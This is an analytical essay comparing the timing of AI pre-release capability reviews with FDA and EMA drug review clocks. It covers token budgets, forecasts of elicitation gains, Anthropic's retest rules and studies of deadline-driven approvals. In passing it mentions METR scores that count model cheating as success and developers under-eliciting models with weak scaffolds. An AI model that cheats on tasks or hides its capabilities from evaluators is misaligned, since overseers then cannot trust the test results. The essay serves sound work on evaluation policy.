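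Older models often gained little from larger budgets. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. METR later gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made a negligible difference on the hacking benchmark Cybench. But a single doubling is a weak test, because at the rate in AISI's example it would add about 5 points, a gain that could easily go undetected with a small set of tasks.

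Making a model work longer can even lower its score. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran five models in four domains and forced each to keep working until it had used its whole budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. AISI's curves cannot fall this way because AISI counts a task as solved from the first success onwards. That method suits attacks, where one success is enough. The forced runs are closer to ordinary office work, where a model can spoil a correct answer by continuing to edit it.

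### Money or calendar time

A reviewer can run hundreds of attempts at once, so most gains from larger budgets require money and hardware but little extra calendar time. The exception is a single attempt that takes days. Reviewers need such attempts only if many short ones can't replace a long one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Making separate attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best solution overall is ten times as likely to be in a group of attempts ten times as large. The agents improved throughout, but at large budgets their gains slowed until extending an attempt raised scores no faster than making more attempts.

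In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found a clearer difference between long and repeated attempts. The number of tokens a model needs to succeed at any one task falls within a fairly narrow range. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, 20 attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail, even though they use the same total as one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a fixed budget worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks where the model changes files and builds on its earlier work. Reviewers testing for hacking therefore need long attempts, but they can run all of them in parallel.

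They also need to know when to stop paying. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

This figure is very high with a tiny budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the figure is lowest. That budget is a good guide to what an attacker seeking value for money would spend, but a government-backed attacker might pay far more for one important success. Reviewers concerned about such attackers would have to test with larger budgets.

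Extra money helps less with the repairs between runs, because they have to be done one after another. A team can fit several rounds of repairs into 20 business days, so the benefit of having 90 days depends more on whether the team still has new things to try.

### The chance of finding a new method

Suppose there is one decisive method that would let a model complete a dangerous task, and each tester has a 0.1% chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that someone finds it within n tester-days is

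P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Ten testers working for 20 days put in 200 tester-days and have an 18% chance of discovering the capability. Over 90 days they put in 900, and the chance rises to 59%. After release, 1,000 users who each spend ten days on the problem put in 10,000 user-days, and the chance rises to 99.995%.

The 0.1% is invented, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Chance per person per day | Ten testers, 20 days | Ten testers, 90 days | 10,000 user-days |
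|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 9% | 63% |

Extending a review from 20 days to 90 helps most when the method is moderately hard to find, because testers will usually find an easy one within 20 days and probably miss a very hard one even in 90. For ten testers, the extra 70 days raise the chance of finding the method by at most about 51 percentage points, when each tester has a roughly 0.2% chance of finding it per day.

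The formula also treats testers and days as interchangeable, so 45 testers would have the same 59% chance in 20 days as 10 testers would in 90 days. If a government believed the formula, it should hire more testers before delaying a release.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, so that each day brings the same chance regardless of earlier results. METR's repeated runs show how misleading this assumption can be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was around 50%. If every run had an independent 50% chance, six runs would solve a task at least once 98% of the time, but GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks.

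Testers may have similar blind spots, since they often share tools, training and favourite techniques. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no one on the team would think of the decisive method, and otherwise each tester has a 0.2% chance per day of finding it. Each tester's average daily chance is still 0.1%, but the team's chance of success is now 16% after 20 days and 42% after 90. Because it can never exceed 50%, adding ten people with a different background would help more than adding months.

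But a long review may be more valuable than the formula suggests, because a tester who has studied a model for a month may have a better chance of finding a capability on day 30 than on day 1. New outside tools can also raise the chance. If someone publishes a much better scaffold on day 60, testers in a 90-day review can use it, while a 20-day review would have ended too early, however many testers it had.

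Users are not independent either, because they copy one another, and most are less skilled than professional testers. If a user-day is only a hundredth as likely to lead to discovery as a tester-day, 10,000 user-days give a 10% chance of discovery. But a popular model can quickly accumulate a million user-days, which again makes discovery almost certain. Users also come from many more professions than any review team, so they are less likely to share one blind spot.

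### Replacing time with a safety margin

Reviewers who cannot wait for later discoveries can allow for them in advance, either by extending the capability curve to budgets larger than they could test or by adding a margin for the progress they expect before the next review. A model then passes only if its adjusted capability stays below the danger threshold.

METR (2026) considers a single score adequate when the curve is nearly flat and the budget is reasonable. For curves that are still rising, METR lists two common patterns. In the first, each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points, and in the second, it multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 10% with 1 million tokens and 20% with 10 million. At 1 billion tokens, it would score 40% under the first pattern and 80% under the second. Both patterns fit the first two scores exactly, so reviewers would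 need to test at least one more budget to choose between them.

The slowing gains in *When Agents Slow Down* favour the lower forecast, though that study measured solution quality rather than success rates. METR also points out that an agent may plan differently if it knows it has a week to work rather than a day. The early part of a long run is therefore an imperfect substitute for a short run.

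A reviewer can also extend the curve to account for falling token prices. If tokens became ten times cheaper in a year, the same money would buy ten times as many, so the reviewer could use the score predicted at ten times today's token budget. This accounts for users who spend more tokens on methods the reviewer has already tested, but not for a new scaffold or further training.

The other kind of margin uses a trend over time. If the measure is a time horizon, the rule is

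H × 2^(m ÷ d) < T

where H is the measured horizon, T is the danger threshold, m is the number of months until the next test and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose H is 3 hours, T is 10 hours and the next test is six months away. With a doubling time of 8 months the forecast is 5 hours, and with 4.7 months it is 7.3 hours. The model passes in both cases. With 2.9 months the forecast is 12.6 hours, and the same model fails.

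These doubling times come from successive models, which improve through new training as well as better elicitation. A single model whose weights stay the same probably improves more slowly, so the rule may hold back some harmless models. But researchers have not systematically measured improvement from elicitation alone, so a reviewer who wanted a smaller allowance would have to guess.

### Anthropic's six-month rule

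Anthropic tried to deal with this in its early safety policy by requiring retests. The 2023 version, quoted in the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation (a measure of training scale) and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing.

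Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month interval. A new or existing model needed a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. Staff had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In effect, the model had to be far enough below the threshold that about six months of ordinary progress would not bring it there.

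In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict whether a model had the buffer required by the earlier policy, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers, but the company called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee commenting on the published review said the tests had missed a significant amount, but the models were far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter.

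Poor tests can be enough when a model is far below a capability threshold, but that gap narrows as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to say confidently that its models had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, centers its recommendations for the industry on developers making a strong argument for safety. It says Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This standard is more flexible than a six-month rule, but it gives outsiders less to check. Two developers could make very different assumptions about later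 gains and each still consider its own argument strong.

### How well forecasts have held up

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains one of the most detailed calculations of a safety margin. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of possible starting points and growth rates. It also allowed for OpenAI having had similar models internally before the release. Using a value near the top of the range, it projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, about five times the measured figure. Most other ways of doing the calculation gave results below 20 hours, and METR considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

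In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. That exceeds the worst case METR had projected for the following month. The projection covered only OpenAI, so the result doesn't refute it, but a regulator who had applied the same margin to the whole industry would have underestimated this model.

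The result for OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is ambiguous. METR's lower figure, about 11 hours, is within the forecast, but the figure that counts cheating as success is far above it. The choice of scoring rule changed the figure by much more than the forecast's entire fivefold margin.

AISI's estimates of progress in hacking have also changed quickly. In November 2025 it thought that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of Epoch's own trend and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. An allowance for six months of ordinary progress would have covered GPT-5.5 but fallen about a month short for Mythos Preview.

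Forecasts from existing test results are more accurate when new models resemble old ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and used a few known scores to predict the missing ones. For 27 newly released models, predictions from five known scores had a median error of 4.8 points. The public scores came from inconsistent set-ups, but a reviewer could still use the predictions to skip routine tests and spend the time testing the model on dangerous tasks.

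Jorgensen and colleagues offer a way to decide which models need that attention that takes little compute. They could distinguish one generation of models from the next with 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each. The full evaluation consisted of 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, so the short runs allow less than a thousandth as many tokens in total. However, the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a model would be able to complete, and those tasks may matter most to a reviewer.

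*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar limit. The researchers asked a language model to compare how different models had solved easy tasks, then used the comparisons to predict ability on harder tasks. Their prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that new models would match the average of older ones. But when they applied the method to early 2025, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A margin based on past models is least reliable when developers change how they build models, which is also when reviewers have the strongest reason to keep testing.

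## How drug review clocks work

Under US law from 1938 to 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took no action for 60 days. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval, however long the agency takes. The deadlines that companies now plan around date from 1992. They put pressure on the FDA, but a company must still wait for approval if the agency misses one.

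### The 1938 default and thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the mixture for safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before they sold it.

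An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA intervened, so doing nothing had the same effect as approving the drug. The agency could postpone that date to as late as 180 days after filing if it needed more time to study the drug, and it could refuse an unsafe drug after offering the company a hearing.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in West Germany and Britain. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She and her colleagues thought many of the doctors' reports in the file were closer to testimonials than studies. In November, shortly before the 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. An incomplete application did not count as filed, so the 60 days started again when the company sent more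 data. Kelsey used this power repeatedly, while Merrell complained to her superiors.

During those extra months, evidence of harm appeared in other countries. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and its German maker withdrew it. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. Worldwide, more than 10,000 children had been born with these defects.

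Kelsey kept the drug off the US market long enough for people in other countries to discover the birth defects. The US therefore learned about them from foreign patients' use of the drug rather than from closer study of the application. A national AI reviewer can seldom learn this way, because most frontier models become available in many countries at once.

The delay did not protect every American either. Merrell had already handed out more than 2.5 million tablets through over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and the law put few limits on such testing. METR has similarly warned that an AI model can do harm inside a company before any release review.

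Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and the company had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA much more control over tests on people. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agreed to a longer period.

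The FDA had a legal limit of 180 days to review a drug, but nothing happened if it took longer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues) defines a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for missing it, so the 180 days were not a deadline by that definition. The median review took 26.6 months between 1980 and 1992, more than four times the legal limit, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024).

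OpenAI's proposal to let a developer release its model if CAISI runs out of time would apply the 1938 default to AI. Kelsey's experience suggests one way to make that default safer: start the clock only when the submission is complete. For an AI model, a complete submission could mean the final checkpoint, a version without trained refusals and the developer's best scaffold. The published US order sets no such condition. But a reviewer who can keep declaring a submission incomplete can block a product without formally refusing it. In Kelsey's case that saved lives, but supporters of short AI reviews fear this kind of undeclared veto.

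### Fees in exchange for goals

The slow reviews of the 1980s angered drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) was a bargain between the FDA, Congress and these groups. Companies would pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would commit to finishing reviews on time. The goal was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. After 1997 the standard goal fell to 10 months.

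The FDA and the industry negotiate the detailed goals in a "commitment letter", and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Unlike the 180-day deadline, these goals carry a penalty, because the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff at the next renewal if it performed badly.

The FDA has to meet its main goals for only 90% of applications. If 50 applications arrive in a year, five can run late without the agency missing its target, so reviewers have some room for unusually hard cases. But as Carpenter and colleagues explain, a late drug can no longer count towards the year's goal, so the agency has far less reason to hurry. A reviewer with one drug in its ninth month and another, already late, in its eleventh has an incentive to finish the first, even if patients need the second more.

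Reviews became much faster. The median review time fell to 9.9 months for drugs approved between mid-2012 and 2022, according to Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, gives current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. Those medians equal the current goals of 10 and six months plus a two-month check at the start, so the typical successful application takes almost exactly as long as the goals allow.

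The Chamber credits PDUFA's combination of money, structure and predictability. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that tried to separate the effect of the money from the rest. A 2003 study led by Daniel Carpenter found that every 100 extra staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, and concluded that the government could have achieved nearly all of the improvement by moving money within the FDA. The economist Mary Olson found in 2004 that the user-fee programme cut the average review time by 34% even after she accounted for extra resources.

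If staffing explains most of the improvement, a government that wants quick AI reviews should hire testers for CAISI before it sets a tight deadline. If Olson is right, a deadline with money attached can speed up an agency that already has enough staff. Neither study shows that a deadline would help an understaffed agency, which Khan expects CAISI to be.

### A present-day review

The current rules are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the process normally begins at least two months before the company applies, when it meets the FDA to agree on what a complete application will contain. The full report of a large clinical trial must arrive with the application, though a few minor items can follow up to 30 days later.

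The FDA then has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency can refuse to file it, and the review clock never starts. A company that disagrees can insist on filing "over protest", but the FDA will then hold no progress meetings, will generally ignore any new data the company sends, and will review a later resubmission only when it has staff to spare.

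The 10-month or six-month clock starts at the end of the 60 days. The table shows the dates for an application that arrives on 1 January 2027.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA files the application or refuses it | By 2 March 2027 | By 2 March 2027 |
| The FDA sends the company its early concerns and a timetable | By 16 March 2027 | By 16 March 2027 |
| Outside advisers meet, if the FDA wants their opinion | By 2 November 2027 | By 22 July 2027 |
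| Goal date | 2 January 2028 | 2 September 2027 |
| Goal date after a three-month extension | 2 April 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

About halfway through the review, the FDA calls the company to describe any serious problems its reviewers have found. The two sides meet near the end, when the reviewers should have finished their main assessments. Few problems should therefore surprise the company on the goal date.

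The FDA can extend the goal date by three months if the company sends a major amendment, such as the report of a large new safety study. It can do the same if it discovers that the company left a factory that needs inspecting off its list. The agency can grant only one extension for a major amendment in each round of review. The amendment should normally contain information that could lead to approval in that round, which stops the agency from using extensions to delay a refusal.

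The review ends with an approval or a complete response letter, which tells the company why the FDA cannot approve the drug in its present form. The company can fix the problems and apply again, and the FDA then aims to decide within two months for small changes and six months for larger ones. If the FDA sends such a letter on 2 January 2028 and the company takes five months to answer it with large changes, the new goal date is 2 December 2028. That is almost two years after the first application, even though the FDA has met every goal.

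The FDA's goal is to "review and act on" applications, and a complete response letter counts as acting. The law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* likewise says that PDUFA "does not presuppose any regulatory outcome". If the goal date passes with no decision, the company still can't sell the drug. The clock never forces an approval, because an overworked reviewer can run late or send a complete response letter.

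Companies dislike both outcomes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many complete response letters, often over factory problems, for drugs it eventually approves. For the public, such a letter has an advantage over an informal delay because the agency has to give reasons. De Mooy's proposal would require AI reviewers to give reasons too.

### Decisions in one to two months

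In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a pilot programme of national priority vouchers for much faster reviews. Each voucher entitles a company to a decision on one product in one to two months. The product must serve one of five national priorities, which include lower prices and American manufacturing. The standards for approval stay the same, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

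*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency has awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. Much of the work happens before the 30-to-60-day final review starts. Companies first spend about 60 days sending material and settling problems with reviewers, and then a filing check takes two to three weeks. The whole process takes about three and a half to four and a half months, compared with eight for an ordinary priority drug. The deadline is also flexible. When FDA announced the first nine vouchers, it reserved the right to take longer if an application was incomplete, a factory broke the rules or its scientists saw another reason to.

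Some of these drugs were also easier to review than most. The first drug with a new active ingredient on the FDA's list of voucher approvals was approved in April 2026, after four other products. One of the four was a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug the agency already knew well. So the results don't show that the FDA could review a typical new drug this quickly. The first approval came only in December 2025, so it is too soon to tell whether the faster reviews missed safety problems.

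Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Others object to how the FDA chose the companies. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This doesn't prove favouritism, since lower prices are one of the programme's official aims. But officials who can offer a much faster review have something valuable to trade, and so would an AI agency that could choose which developers got a short review.

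In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. McGovern relays that the agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and that career scientists again control the timetable for the drugs still under review. But the health department says the pilot is continuing and that the FDA is refining it with feedback from a June hearing.

### The next renewal

The FDA's authority to collect PDUFA fees expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026, after more than a year of negotiations with the industry, the FDA published a draft commitment letter for the following five years. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) reports that the draft largely keeps the existing timelines. It would add an outside assessment of how well the first round of review works. Companies could also meet the FDA about their factories before they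 apply and again after an inspection, which might prevent some of the refusals the Chamber complains about.

Public comments closed in October, and the FDA has to send Congress its final recommendations by 15 January 2027. In November a senior FDA official said the midterm elections would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress let the fees lapse, companies still couldn't sell unapproved drugs, because that ban is permanent law. But reviews would probably slow down as the agency lost money for staff.

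The regular renewals also let both sides correct a goal that works badly. Renewals since 1992 have shortened the standard review, added the 60-day check before the clock starts and introduced the meetings during the review. An AI law could keep its first review deadline in force for only two or three years, so that Congress would have to look at the results before renewing it.

### The European clock

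The European Medicines Agency counts time differently. Its scientific committee has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, but the clock stops while the company answers questions. The first stop comes on day 120, when the committee sends its main list of questions, and usually lasts three to six months. There can be another on day 180, usually of one to three months, if problems remain. The European Commission then makes the final decision. In simple form,

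total assessment time = up to 210 days + days the company spends answering

A company that takes 90 days to answer the first list and 30 to answer the second gets the committee's opinion after at most 330 days. The American clock would keep running during that time. Suppose an FDA reviewer asks for more heart data in month seven of a 10-month review, and the company replies in month nine. The reviewer has about a month left to study the answer, or four if it counts as a major amendment. A European reviewer would have as much time left as when they asked the question.

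Under the European rule, a company that answers slowly delays its own review. The rule's weakness is that nobody knows the total length in advance, and a reviewer who could stop the clock at will could make a short review very long. Allowing stops only at two fixed points in the process limits this risk.

Stopping the clock and extending the deadline could both be useful in AI reviews, for different problems. If testers lose access to a model for four days because the developer's interface breaks, stopping the clock restores those four days. It wouldn't help much if the developer replaced the checkpoint on day 15 of a 20-day review. The testers would have the new version immediately but only five days to repeat 15 days of work, so they would need an extension like the one for a major amendment.

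### Timing a reading and timing a test

Drug reviewers mostly read evidence that already exists. By the time a company applies, it has usually spent years testing the drug on people, and the FDA expects it to submit complete reports of its main trials on the first day. Reviewers then check the company's analysis, inspect factories and ask questions. AI reviewers, by contrast, usually have to produce much of their evidence during the review. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure one model's time horizon.

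Shortening a drug review therefore has a different effect from shortening an AI review. When the standard drug goal fell from 12 months to 10, reviewers had less time to think, but the trials they were reviewing were no smaller. If an AI review falls from 20 working days to three, the testers run fewer tests and so have less evidence to assess. Even the voucher programme, which cut the final review to a month or two, did not shorten the trials, so its record doesn't support an AI review of the same length.

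A government could make AI reviews more like drug reviews by requiring developers to run specified tests before the clock starts. Developers would submit the transcripts with the model, and reviewers could read them, repeat a sample of the tests and spend the rest of their time trying new ones. Developers already do a lot of testing for their own system cards, so this need not add much delay.

Relying on a company's own tests would work less well for AI than it does for drugs. A drug company also wants good results, but it can agree on a trial's design with the FDA beforehand, which limits how far it can shape the outcome. Elicitation has no such agreed design, so a developer that used a weak scaffold could truthfully report that its model failed every dangerous task. AI models also change more between testing and release. Patients in a late trial normally take the same active ingredient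 that the company later sells, while AI developers may keep training a model until days before its release.

The length of an AI review is more like the length of a clinical trial than the FDA's 10-month review period. Regulators base a trial's length on how much evidence they need. For drugs taken for years to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. A similar rule for AI would specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget, and the length of the review would depend on how long that work took.

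## Whether deadlines made drug approvals less safe

Outside researchers have found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a PDUFA deadline, but FDA economists say the link disappears in corrected data. The dispute is about decisions clustered just before a deadline, not how long reviews last. An agency can rush the end of a ten-month review or finish a three-month review without rushing.

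### The 2008 study and the FDA's objections

In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They studied 313 drugs and found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the last two months before its deadline as at other times. Of the drugs approved in those last two months, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, compared with 3% of the rest. A black-box warning is a notice on the label that a drug carries a significant risk of serious or life-threatening harm.

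The FDA immediately disputed the numbers, and Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce them. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's team had put only about 28% of drugs in that group. Drugs that needed a second round of review may explain part of the difference. In later work, Carpenter counted the months from a drug's first application. If he did the same in 2008, he would have left out of that group any drug that the FDA approved just before its resubmission deadline.

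In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures and put his raw data online. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had "missed a whole bunch". In the new figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs.

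Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But if four of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in five. With so few cases, the result could depend on how a handful of records are classified.

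### The larger study of 2012

Carpenter and colleagues tried again in 2012 with more data. They first checked whether deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table shows some of their estimates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline of 1.

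| Month of review | Before PDUFA | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, so the deadline very likely caused the peak. Priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, had a similar peak. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve one in month 6 as in month 4, and 12 times as likely as in month 8. The drop after the 10-month deadline is less certain, because the difference between months 10 and 11 was not statistically significant.

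Carpenter and colleagues then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They accounted for the disease each drug treats, whether it had priority review, how many drugs for the same disease already existed, the company's experience and the year of the application. Compared with other drugs, those approved just before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 70% more safety alerts. Their makers were also somewhat more likely to stop selling a particular dosage form, but this difference could be due to chance.

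The standard errors in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. The data therefore support the claim that these drugs had more problems, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Most of the 337 drugs were probably in the 2008 study too, so the second study is better seen as a fuller analysis of the same history than as independent confirmation.

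Riskier drugs might take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline. To reduce this problem, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The results varied somewhat with the statistical method, but none was significant in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that matching can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

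#### Labels and outside advice

A rushed approval can be dangerous even if the FDA is right to allow the drug, because the label may contain mistakes. The label tells doctors what dose to give, which patients should avoid the drug and what side effects to watch for. Reviewers usually settle it near the end of the review, when little time is left. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to discuss applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels.

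Reviewers may also have less time to consult outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The researchers did not directly test whether hurried labels or a lack of outside advice caused the later safety problems.

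If the explanation is right, some of the later warnings corrected labels that could have been better from the start. Requiring reviewers to finish the main scientific assessment a few weeks before the decision deadline might prevent some of these mistakes without lengthening the review.

Reviewers also have a reason to prefer a rushed decision to a late one. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, and the FDA can lose money for staff if it misses too many. The consequences of a bad approval may take years to appear, and it may never be clear that haste was the cause.

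### The FDA economists' reanalysis

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, joined Schick and Lanthier to challenge the new one in *Time Enough for Safety*. They write that Carpenter and colleagues left out obvious differences between drugs and used data with several clear errors. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

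Nardinelli and Schick also worked on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used the FDA's internal records. It followed 219 drugs whose makers had applied for approval since November 1997. By July 2016, 30 of the drugs had received new black-box warnings and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither outcome was associated with the time window in which the FDA approved the drug or with the size of the drug's clinical trials. The researchers suggest that reviewers may not be able to foresee these problems from the data available before approval.

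Their records should be more complete than an outsider's, although the agency had a stake in the answer. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily miss a doubling of the risk. Its failure to find a significant link is therefore much weaker evidence against one than a precise estimate close to zero would be.

A separate team found evidence supporting Carpenter. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

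The two 2017 studies cover many of the same years and almost the same number of drugs, but they measure different things. Schick, Miller and colleagues left out biologics and counted only withdrawals and black-box warnings. Downing and colleagues also counted public safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 events and can be much less serious than a withdrawal. This wider measure gave them more cases and a better chance of detecting a modest effect, but it was also more likely to include events that made little difference to patients.

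The evidence makes it plausible that last-minute decisions caused some harm. The evidence that deadlines affected when drugs were approved is much stronger, because the peak in approvals moved when the deadline moved. The FDA economists object mainly to the safety comparison, and there are too few withdrawals for either side to settle that dispute by recounting them.

### December approvals

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for the same behaviour around dates that no law had set. They collected data on thousands of approvals from the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. If agencies spread their approvals evenly, about 8.5% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the US and 21% in the other four combined. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

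Holidays had a similar effect. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but those in the US and Europe did not.

Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because reviewers try to finish pending work before a natural break. A reviewer who has been working on five drugs since spring may want to finish them before leaving for Christmas, even if two are not due until February. PDUFA can't explain the pattern, because its deadlines depend on when each company applies. A formal yearly target can't explain it either, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

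They also found about 20% more reports of adverse effects for drugs approved in December than for other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The American estimate was only marginally significant, while the European one was stronger. Busier Decembers had more reports per drug, about 10% more when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

#### Checks on other explanations

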